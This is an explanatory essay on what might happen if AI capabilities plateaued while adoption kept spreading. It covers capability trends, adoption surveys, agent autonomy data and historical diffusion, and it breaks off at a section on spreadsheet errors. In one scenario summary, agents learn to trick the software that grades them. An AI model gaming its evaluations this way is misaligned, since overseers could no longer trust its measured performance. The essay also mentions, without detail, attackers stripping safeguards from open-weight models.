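# If AI stopped improving while its use kept spreading: which risks would grow and what oversight could gain

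## What would it mean for AI to stop improving while its use keeps spreading?

An AI plateau is a period of years in which the most capable AI systems stay about as capable as they were at the start, whatever the cause. During a plateau, businesses, governments and criminals can continue to adopt the technology, prices can keep falling, and developers who started late can catch up with the leaders. Suppose a plateau began with the systems of late 2026 and lasted ten years. Some dangers would grow because people gave the same systems more work. Others might shrink because engineers, regulators and insurers would have time to study systems that had stopped improving.

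AI is improving fast as of December 2026, so this scenario is hypothetical. Because AI is improving and spreading at the same time, it is hard to tell which of the two causes a given harm. Supposing that improvement stops makes it possible to consider the effects of wider use separately.

### Terms

Chatbots, coding assistants and most other current AI products run on models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a developer adjusts by training the model on data until it does well at some objective. Frontier capability is what the most capable AI systems at a given time can do, including unreleased ones.

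An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act over many steps. It might read an invoice, look up the supplier and make the payment, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. An open-weight model is one whose parameters ("weights") anyone can download, run and modify. Customers of a closed model send their requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can watch for abuse, refuse a request or withdraw the model. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its publisher no longer has that control.

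Adoption is the decision of a person or organisation to use a technology. Diffusion is the process by which adoption spreads through an economy and deepens within organisations. The deepening needs a separate measure, intensity of use, which is how much work a user hands to the technology. A survey of adoption alone would count a law firm where one clerk asks a chatbot for synonyms the same as a law firm where agents draft every contract.

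### How fast AI is improving now

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks progress with a measure it calls the time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and for most tasks METR defines the length as the average time taken by those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and the agent's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. The time horizon describes how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent takes, which is usually several times less than a person would need.

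METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or rising about tenfold a year. Public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The earlier pace was slower, with a doubling time of seven months on evidence up to October 2025, according to *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

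It is easy to read too much into these numbers. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers a program can check, and the people it compares AI with are closer to new hires than to employees who know the job. Agents do worse on messier work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a speed-up on three measures, but those measures lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes training easy. Epoch AI cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. The trend itself looks robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in those times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the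 horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A steady trend is poor evidence about where the trend ends. METR sees no sign of slowing in its data, so a curve that levels off fits the data badly. But it also points out that the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would imply very different ceilings. Today's chart would look much the same even if a plateau were to start next year. Few people expect a plateau. In August 2026 the appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the age of AI*, a monitoring page that AI tools help to write and experts review, put the chance of one within 36 months at 5%. The page gives no calculation for this judgement, but given the evidence, 5% seems about right for a stall that nobody chose.

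### Three routes to a plateau

Hobbs and colleagues list several ways developers could stall: larger models and more data could stop adding much capability, training in step-by-step reasoning could fail to carry over from mathematics and code to other work, or investors could withdraw. In this kind of stall, the best models stop improving everywhere, including in secret laboratories and rival states. If the obstacle is technical, money may stay plentiful and go into products and sales, which would speed up the spread of AI. If investors withdraw, safety research and data centres lose funding along with the training of new models.

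Current evidence runs against the technical version. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading developer. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), whose title refers to recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI, summarises the result. Capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025 (range about 1.3 to 3 times), with no observed bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Hobbs and colleagues had already noted that, based on the past record, some useful new algorithms are likely to be found before 2030.

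A deliberate limit on development differs from a technical stall. A law, a treaty or a developer's own decision stops the training of more capable models. Companies did this briefly in 2026, and some draft laws would allow governments to require it. Under such a limit, only the models of developers who obey it stop improving. Chips and research ideas can keep accumulating, and anyone who breaks the limit can still train a more capable model. In a technical stall, there is nothing to gain from trying, because nobody knows how to make a more capable model.

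Finally, governments or developers might limit only the release of better models. Developers would keep training them and using them in-house while the public kept the old ones. Frontier capability would keep rising, but the AI available to customers would not improve. Outsiders would also struggle to tell how wide the gap had become. The published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. METR could still share its broad conclusions about risk. But under a release limit, regulators and the public would depend on similarly redacted documents to learn whether AI had actually stopped improving.

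In a stall, the simplest case, nobody has a better model. Most consequences of use alone apply under all three routes, since a customer with last year's model faces the same errors whatever the reason for the delay.

### What keeps changing when models do not

Most obviously, AI could keep getting cheaper after it stopped improving. Developers can use distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one, to get similar performance from less computing power. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes a plateau in which this work continues until capable models run on ordinary phones and laptops. When AI gets cheaper, people tend to use it more, including for things nobody would have paid for at the old price.

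Developers also keep building products around the model. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the resulting improvements "non-model gains" and sorts them by source. One source is extra computing power during use, which lets the model work longer on a problem or try it several times. Researchers used such a technique to get a small model, Qwen3-4B, to perform on a par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Another source is the software around the model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's makers. The last source is access to restricted assets such as classified data, which only a few institutions hold.

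These gains make "plateau" harder to define. If better software around a frozen model lets it do things no system could do before, frontier capability has gone up. A strict plateau therefore requires that these gains at the frontier have also run out or become small. Most users could still get much more from AI, because their tools and computing power in 2026 fall far short of the best possible arrangement, and they would have ten years to copy the people who have it.

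Users still improve when AI doesn't. Hobbs and colleagues describe plateaued systems as needing detailed prompts, background information and review from the people who use them, and workers can learn to provide all three. They can also learn bad habits, such as approving an agent's work without reading it because the last fifty pieces were fine.

While the leading AI models keep improving, other developers must improve just as fast to keep the gap from growing. If the leaders stopped, any progress by the others would narrow it. Falling costs would help them catch up. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that continued, a level of performance that took $100 million of computing at the start of a plateau would take about $3 million after forty months. The trend might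 not continue, since whatever blocked better models could also block cheaper ones. But open-weight models were only some months behind the leaders in 2026, so their developers could still catch up within a ten-year plateau even if costs fell much more slowly.

Hobbs and colleagues offer passenger aircraft as a historical parallel. Cruising speeds rose quickly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at around 500 knots because drag climbs steeply near the speed of sound. Discussing limits to AI, the Taipei Times (2024) noted that airliners have nonetheless become far more fuel-efficient, safer and cheaper to run. The parallel shows well how effort moves elsewhere when one measure stops improving. It is weaker on who benefits, because people can download some AI models and remove their safeguards, which they cannot do with an airliner.

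### A simple accounting of harm

A rough formula keeps these changes apart:

**expected harm = tasks done × failure rate × share of failures not caught × loss per failure**

The failure rate is the share of tasks on which a system does something harmful or wrong, including tasks where it does exactly what a criminal asked. A failure counts as caught when a person or another program stops it before it does damage.

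Suppose a company uses AI agents to process a million invoices a year. The agents get 2% wrong, staff miss a tenth of the errors, and each missed error costs $200. That makes 20,000 errors a year, 2,000 of them missed, and a loss of $400,000. Some years later, the company processes ten million invoices a year with the same model, which still gets 2% wrong. Staff have grown used to the model and now miss a fifth of its errors. The company has also let the agents make payments directly, so each missed error costs $2,000. Staff now miss 40,000 errors a year, and the company loses $80 million, 200 times as much as before.

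A plateau would hold constant at most part of the second factor, the failure rate. That rate depends on the model, but also on which tasks people give it, how they instruct it, what tools it has and whether somebody is trying to trick it. The choice of task can matter a lot. In METR's data on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users who learned which tasks it could do reliably could cut the failure rate steeply without a better model, but they would raise it if those successes led them to hand over longer and more unusual tasks.

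The formula also shows how fast protection must improve to keep total harm constant. If the number of tasks grows by 30% a year, the product of the other three factors must fall by about 23% a year. After ten years, there would be nearly fourteen times as many tasks, and that product would have to be about 7% of its starting value.

The formula estimates gross harm. People doing the same invoices by hand would also have made mistakes, so the net effect of handing work to AI could be smaller or even favourable. Averages also hide whether failures happen singly or all at once. Goemans and colleagues warn of monoculture, where many organisations rely on the same model or provider and one flaw reaches all of them. A thousand simultaneous failures can do far more harm than a thousand scattered ones. The formula also misses harms that build up slowly and don't belong to any single task, such as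 the loss of skill in people who no longer practise.

### Three attempts to imagine it

Of the scenarios in Hobbs and colleagues, "Progress Stalls" comes closest to a true plateau. The OECD rates AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale where 5 means roughly human level. In this scenario, every rating in 2030 is the same as in 2025, at 2 or 3, while companies keep building applications and more people use them. In one variant, agents become better at monitoring their own work, which makes them reliable enough to carry out simple computer tasks alone, but AI does not advance more broadly. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities, but they judge that the evidence cannot rule out a plateau.

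The OECD's scenario assumed that the time horizon for software tasks would double once more and stop at about four hours. By February 2026 it had already reached 12 hours, according to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). If AI stopped improving now, agents would therefore be able to do considerably more unsupervised than the OECD assumed. The scenario also mainly describes AI's abilities and includes little about whether the resulting world would be safe.

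Özcan and colleagues take that up in "The Plateau", in which developers run short of good training data, agents learn to trick the software that grades them, adoption grows slowly and funding dries up. A fictional company then stakes everything on one last training run with five times the computing power of any public model. In the ending called "A Bright Winter", the run disappoints and AI shares collapse. Open models keep prices low, and doctors learn to cross-check what AI recommends. Cybercrime rises, but large firms and essential services have good defences.

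In "Decentralised Mayhem", the training run succeeds. Four months later, a rival releases an open-weight model of similar ability, with safeguards meant to survive tampering. A research collective breaks them by December 2027, few organisations heed warnings to upgrade their security, and automated attacks overwhelm smaller companies and local governments. The story is a plausible account of how a plateau might end, but it is weaker evidence about plateaus than it first appears, because the disaster starts with a jump in capability. Open models circulate in both endings, which differ in how capable the released model is and whether anyone prepared for it.

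The British exercise allows a cleaner comparison because two of its five scenarios describe AI's capabilities in 2030 in almost the same way. The Government Office for Science scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six scales. A high security score means AI causes less trouble, and a high distribution score means many developers compete and models are easy to get.

| Scale | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
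|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 |
| Distribution and access | 3 | 5 |
| Security | 4 | 2 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 |

The two-point gap in security between Slow Burn and Open Frontier comes partly from open models and partly from how organisations use AI. Hacking skill and safety budgets don't explain it, because in both scenarios AI outperforms human experts at cybersecurity and investment cuts have held back safety research. In Open Frontier, open models nearly match closed ones, and attackers remove their safeguards and use them where no developer is watching. This raises the failure rate in the accounting above, because more of the tasks are harmful by design. Organisations in Open Frontier also often give AI extensive access and autonomy, while those in Slow Burn limit both, partly because of legal liability and public hostility.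 Those limits reduce the number of tasks and the loss from each failure.

The remaining difference is the offence-defence balance, or how much attackers must spend to do damage compared with what defenders must spend to prevent it. In Slow Burn, defenders use AI to find and fix flaws and to write software with fewer bugs, and they generally keep up. In Open Frontier, attackers run automated campaigns that last for weeks, and defenders generally fall behind. The narrative explains why open models help attackers, but not why defenders, who can download the same models, gain so much less from them. That unexplained difference is the weakest part of the comparison, and much of the security gap between the two scenarios depends on it.

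Neither British scenario is strictly a plateau. Progress slows only after 2028, and even a capability score of 1 means systems "substantially more capable than those available today". An adoption score of 1 still means widespread use.

All three groups also assumed their results. The Centre for Future Generations combined its staff's own assessment with feedback from outside experts. The British method dates from 2023, when the office listed 32 combinations of extreme outcomes, discarded the incoherent ones and had experts vote for the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. This kind of procedure favours contrasting scenarios. It can show that a given level of capability is compatible with very different amounts of harm, but people chose the security scores as inputs, so the scores are not findings. Access, adoption and cooperation all change between Slow Burn and Open Frontier,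 so comparing the two cannot show how much each factor contributes. That would take mixed cases at the same level of capability, such as cautious users in a world full of open models, or heavy users in a world of closed ones. Another of the five scenarios, "Transformation Economy", combines dominant closed models with heavy use and a great deal of autonomy for AI, but its capability score is 3, so using it in the comparison would change the level of capability too.

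## How long do technologies take to spread, and how far has AI spread?

If AI stopped improving, the amount of work people hand to it would depend on how fast organisations adopt the AI they can already buy. Economists have measured the speed of adoption for technologies going back two centuries, and several surveys now track it for AI. The surveys' headline figures differ almost fourfold, largely because they count different things.

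### The S-shaped curve

The share of potential users who have adopted a technology, plotted against time, usually looks like a stretched S. Growth is slow while the product is costly and unfamiliar, fast once many people have seen it work, and slow again when most of those left have little use for it. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

**share at time t = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))**

Here L is the ceiling, the share that eventually adopts. The midpoint m is the date when adoption reaches half of L, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. If the ceiling is 100%, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows by the same percentage every year.

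Imitation can produce this shape because later users learn from earlier ones, so adoption is fastest when there are many users to learn from and many people who have yet to adopt. Falling prices can also produce it, because firms differ in how much a technology is worth to them. As the price steadily falls, the few firms that value the technology most adopt it first, followed by the large middle group and then the few that value it least. Neither mechanism requires the technology to improve, so AI could keep spreading along such a curve even if it stopped improving.

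The logistic curve describes when people first use a technology, though, not how heavily they use it. A household gets its first telephone only once, but it can make more calls every year after that. *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption*, which uses phone calls as an example, notes that the curve fits traditional counts of adopters, a tradition going back to the economist Zvi Griliches in 1957. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that it does not fit measures that include how heavily adopters use the technology.

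### Why deep use comes later

Electricity is the standard example of a technology that spread slowly. Generating stations were running in New York and London by 1881. *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT*, an essay on the economic historian Paul David, reports that at the end of the 19th century 3% of homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. In 1990, David used this example to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much.

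In his explanation, as summarised by the History News Network, a steam-powered factory had one huge engine, and belts carried its power to every machine at the same speed. Builders stacked the floors around the engine, and the position of the belts determined how work moved through the building. Owners who replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor kept the same belts and layout and saved little.

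The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, a change that *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces from 1880 to 1930. Factories then needed less energy to drive their machines, but Devine considers it more important that they got more output from the same capital and labour. Owners could now arrange machines in the order of the work, but this meant putting up new buildings, retraining workers and finding good layouts by experiment. Owners whose old plants still ran had reason to wait. Productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated markedly after the First World War, almost forty years after the first power stations. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes this acceleration to the new kind of factory.

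Technologies have also taken decades to spread between countries. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention, and newer ones sooner. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the work to 31 technologies, including recent ones in computing and energy, and found an average lag of 41 years. It also found that developing economies used the technologies only about half as intensively as advanced ones. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies, but falling further behind in how widely they used them. If AI follows the same pattern, it will reach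 most countries early in a plateau, and countries will differ in how much they use it.

The 45-year average is a poor forecast for AI. A researcher could count from the first neural networks in the 1950s or from ChatGPT's release in 2022, and the results would differ by decades. The older technologies also improved as they spread. Some late adopters of the electric motor were presumably waiting for a better or safer one, and few important technologies have spread for decades without improving. If AI stopped improving, there would be no better models to attract new buyers, but buyers would also have one less reason to wait.

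### The argument for speed limits

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor generalize from cases like electricity. They argue that inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products are separate stages, each with its own speed limit. They conclude that a laboratory breakthrough cannot transform the economy overnight, and they expect the largest effects to take decades.

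"AI as Normal Technology" argues that safety is the main limit on AI's spread in work where mistakes are costly. It cites a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most used decades-old statistical techniques, and none used modern methods such as the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Complicated models can fail in ways that testing misses. For example, the health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results relied partly on the judgment of doctors who already suspected sepsis.

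Outside such work, AI spreads only as fast as people and organisations change their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) in August 2024, but for only somewhere between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. Products also need practice in the real world. A program can learn chess in hours by playing itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could safely attempt only slightly harder journeys at each step. Much of the knowledge in a company is unwritten, so this learning has to happen separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

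None of these limits depends on AI getting better. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, deep adoption would still be under way at the end of a ten-year plateau, and the number of tasks AI is used for would still be rising. But their evidence on safety is narrower than their conclusion. It covers tools for decisions about individuals, which officials and hospital managers choose through formal procedures, while an employee can open a chatbot without asking anyone.

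### The case that AI is different

A factory owner who wanted electricity had to buy motors and string wires, whereas a firm can get AI through a browser, a phone or an update to software it already has. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the right comparisons are social media, search engines and smartphones, which took off within years. It also objects to measuring adoption by surveys of adults, which leave out companies whose own software sends requests to a model all day.

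AI can also do part of its own installation. According to the same reply, AI wrote about 90% of the code of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Agents can connect a model to an old database or write the small programs that make the model useful in a particular office. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), found that 32% of respondents worked for organisations that had decided against buying at least one piece of software because they could build it with coding agents. New firms also adopt AI quickly because they have no old routines to replace. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* found that 10% of small businesses in its 2025 cohort had paid for an AI service within six months.

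But the same ease makes shallow use more likely. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports a Census Bureau survey that asked American firms what they had done in order to use AI. Of the firms using it, 64% had changed nothing, 15% had trained existing staff, 15% had built new workflows, and just over 1% had hired anyone with AI skills. Most adopters have thus added AI without changing how they work, like the factory owner who replaced the engine but kept the belts.

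An agent can write the software for a hospital's new admissions system, but it cannot settle who is liable for a wrong decision, obtain permission to use patient records or persuade nurses to trust the result. So AI probably speeds up first use, and deep use in work that is mainly software, but leaves much of the organisational delay in place elsewhere. *AI is Not Normal Technology* allows that Narayanan and Kapoor "might be completely right about diffusion" and still be wrong about what AI eventually does to society.

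### Counting the users

The best count of AI use among American businesses comes from a survey the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. It covers 1.2 million firms in rotating groups of 200,000, and about 20,000 firms answered each round in late 2025. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put use at 19.8% in the round that closed on 3 May. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's running table of the Bureau's results, shows a rise from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026.

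The Bureau changed its question twice. Until November 2025 it asked whether a firm had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services", which would exclude a plumber who used a chatbot to write to customers. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* had criticized this wording, and the Bureau replaced it with "in any of its business functions". The measured rate then rose from about 10% to 20%, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, so figures from before and after the change can't be compared.

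The Bureau also changed its wording because of an executive order. From 19 October 2026, it asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name seems to have confused few people.

Larger firms are more likely to use AI. Willison averaged six consecutive surveys up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% in each size group below 50 employees.

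Several other sources give much higher figures. Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bills, counts the customers that paid for an AI product in a given month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's index with the Census and McKinsey figures. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports what American employees say about their own work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve, compares the Census survey with a household survey and with the American executive survey that *Firm Data on AI* draws on.

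| Source | What counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census data in Kent Applied | US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Household survey in Allen | US workers who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Gallup | US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | August 2026 | 53% |
| Ramp index in Benaich | Ramp's US customers that paid for AI that month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
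| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries that use AI | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
| US executive survey in Allen | Share of the workforce employed by firms that use AI | November 2025 | 78% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

Estimates of AI adoption differ partly because some count firms and others count workers. By Allen's figures, 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers. The 0.9% of firms with at least 250 employees employ 56%. Weighting firms by employment therefore changes an estimate from one that mostly describes small businesses to one that mostly describes large ones.

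Allen considers such differences in sampling and units the most important reason for the gaps. Another Census result suggests that they matter less than Allen thinks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on a special round of the Census survey, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting the same answers by employment raised the figure to 32%. The executive survey, also weighted by employment, gave 78% at about the same time. Weighting accounts for 14 points of the 60-point gap between the two surveys.

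Most of the rest must come from who answers and how they interpret the question. The Census Bureau asks about the past two weeks, which excludes occasional users, and Allen suggests that firms accustomed to its older, narrower question may still report only substantial use. About one in ten respondents answers "do not know". Senior executives know more about their firms but may feel pressure to present them as up to date. Only about a tenth of the firms the Bureau contacts respond, so the answers could be unrepresentative in ways that weighting by firm size does not correct.

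The Ramp and McKinsey figures describe particular groups. Ramp's customers are firms that chose a modern payments company. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that Ramp's index misses free tools and AI built into other products. A payment also does not prove that anyone used the product. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, where regular use somewhere in the business is almost certain. The Census figure is the most reliable of these figures for the share of ordinary American firms that use AI. The household survey and Gallup agree fairly well on the share of workers who use it, after allowing for nine months of growth between them.

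### How much the users use it

People spend much less time using AI than any of these percentages suggests. More than two-thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues use AI in a typical week, but for only 1.5 hours on average, or under 4% of a 40-hour week. About nine in ten report that AI has had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. Over the next three, the executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%.

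In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents say AI has improved their own productivity, but only 37% say it has added anything to their organisation's profits, about the same share as a year earlier. Some of the time saved may go into longer documents or breaks, and people may overestimate how much a tool they enjoy using helps them. The factory precedent suggests another reason, which is that finishing one step faster adds little to output if the next step is as slow as before. Among the adopters in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% use AI in three or fewer business functions, most commonly sales and marketing.

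Nonetheless, American employees are using AI at work more often. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, written for Gallup, reports that in the summer of 2025, 45% of them used AI at work at least a few times a year and 10% used it daily. A year later the figures were 53% and 16%. The share using AI at all had grown by about a sixth, and the share using it daily by more than half.

### Finance, health care and other sectors

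Sectors rank in broadly the same order in the Census Bureau's figures for the survey that closed in early May and in Gallup's figures for workers, except for health care. HR Grapevine (2025) reported Gallup's 2025 breakdown, and Gallup's own page gives daily use for 2026.

| Sector | Firms using AI, spring 2026 | Workers using AI at all, summer 2025 | Workers using AI daily, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
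| Information or technology | 39.7% | 76% | 44% |
| Finance | 33.9% | 58% | 29% |
| Health care | 21.9% | 37% | 8–17% |
| Retail | about 14% | 33% | 8–17% |
| All sectors | 19.8% | 45% | 16% |

Health care firms are slightly more likely than the average firm to use AI, but health care workers are less likely than the average worker to use it. The most likely explanation is that the Census Bureau counts a small medical practice as a firm that uses AI even if only one doctor uses it to write up notes, and there are many such practices. Much of the workforce, however, is made up of nurses and care workers, who spend their day with patients. In Kent Applied's table, nursing and residential homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services, which fits this explanation. The sector also includes social services such as child care.

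In finance, both firms and workers use AI at well above average rates. Much of the work is already text and numbers on a screen. Allen found that use in finance was still growing fast in late 2025, when growth in most other large sectors had slowed. This affects how much harm a plateau could do, because the sectors furthest ahead include some where an error can quickly cost a lot of money.

### How much agents do unattended

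Surveys seldom cover how much an agent may do before a person looks at its work. The most detailed data come from one developer, Anthropic. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code sessions and nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models.

Half the time, Claude Code worked unattended for less than about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was stopped. But the longest stretches grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when better models came out. Anthropic infers that users could safely hand over more work than they do, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang".

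Experienced users also supervised differently. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching for problems. Some of the difference may be due to selection, since people who distrusted the agent from the start were less likely to reach 750 sessions. If experience is the main cause, the number of unattended actions would keep rising after AI stopped improving, as today's newcomers gained experience.

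A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of actions by customers' agents. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 67% of actions on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. The figures cover only one company's models, one of which classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see whether anyone checked the work later. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the actions, so the data describe programmers better than bankers or nurses.

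*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents across a wider range of industries. Of 86 systems in use or on trial, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Builders often limited their agents' autonomy deliberately, giving up some capability for reliability. The 68% figure is a rough estimate because respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks and from events about agents, and it doesn't cover changes since the survey ended in October 2025.

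Since then, people have begun to delegate work to AI for longer and more routinely. A later Anthropic analysis of sessions up to April 2026 found that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. In McKinsey's survey, 40% of respondents at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue reported use of agents beyond the trial stage in 2026, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%.

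### A projection

The Census figures allow a rough projection of first use. In mid-November 2025, 17.3% of firms used AI, or 0.21 users for every non-user. By early October 2026, the share was 24.6% and the ratio 0.33. The ratio grew by 56% in 46 weeks, or about 66% a year, which corresponds to k = 0.50 in the logistic formula. If the ratio keeps growing at that rate and the ceiling for adoption is 100% of firms, half of firms will use AI around the end of 2028, 2.2 years after October 2026, and 90% will use it by the spring of 2033, after 6.6 years.

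Older data support the slope. According to Tabarrok, use under the narrower question rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, which also gives a k of about 0.5. But the pace was uneven within the past year. Use grew more than twice as fast from May to October as from November to May, and a forecast based on either period alone, or one that assumed a lower ceiling, would be very different.

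| Assumption | Years until half of firms use AI | Years until 90% do |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling 100%, pace of the whole period | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| Ceiling 100%, pace of November to May | 3.5 | 10.4 |
| Ceiling 100%, pace of May to October | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| Ceiling 80%, pace of the whole period | 2.5 | Never |
| Ceiling 60%, pace of the whole period | 3.2 | Never |

Two points are not enough to tell where a curve will level off. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* describes the share of businesses using AI as "rapidly approaching 100%", although Ramp's own index stood at about 56% in September. Most American firms have fewer than five employees, and a two-week window will always miss some that use AI only occasionally. Respondents may also stop noticing AI once it is an ordinary part of their accounting software, and the measured share would then level off while actual use kept rising.

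Firms' own expectations are useful as a short-range check, but they are little help in predicting adoption in 2033. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did, according to TechInformed's report on a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. If AI stopped improving, adoption could slow down or speed up. It could slow down because some firms adopted AI when newer models could do what older ones could not, and those gains would end. It could speed up because firms would no longer have to keep repairing what they had built when new models came out. Pan and colleagues found that a new model can break an agent built around its predecessor.

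The total amount of work given to AI can grow far more through heavier use per firm than through more firms adopting it. The share of firms using AI is 24.6%, so it can only about quadruple. In Ramp's data for the summer of 2026, reported by TechInformed, the median adopter spent $12 per employee a month on AI, while the median among the top 1% of adopters was $7,401. Suppose that by the end of a plateau 90% of firms used AI and the typical adopter spent $120 per employee a month, about a sixtieth of that top 1% median. Ordinary firms would then spend about 37 times as much on AI as they do now, and the number of tasks they gave it would grow by more than that if prices fell. Spending across the whole economy would grow by less, because the heaviest users already account for a large part of it.

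## What happened to errors as spreadsheets spread?

The spreadsheet is a useful precedent for an AI plateau because its basic design changed little after the mid-1980s, while its use kept growing for decades. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, went on sale in 1979. It showed a grid of cells, each holding a number, a label or a formula, and recalculated the formulas whenever a number changed. TinyFish's *the 110 million cell* notes that business users could build their own calculations without waiting for a programmer. Lotus 1-2-3 added charts and simple database functions in 1983, and Microsoft released Excel for the Macintosh in 1985. Later versions hold far more rows and offer more functions, but they still use a grid of cells and formulas.

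By 2000, tens of millions of managers and professionals were creating hundreds of millions of spreadsheets a year, according to *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000). Raymond Panko, of the University of Hawaii, has collected much of the research on how often these spreadsheets are wrong. Many of them are large. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that the energy company Enron left behind 9,120 spreadsheets with formulas, containing more than 20 million formula cells in total.

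### How often people make mistakes

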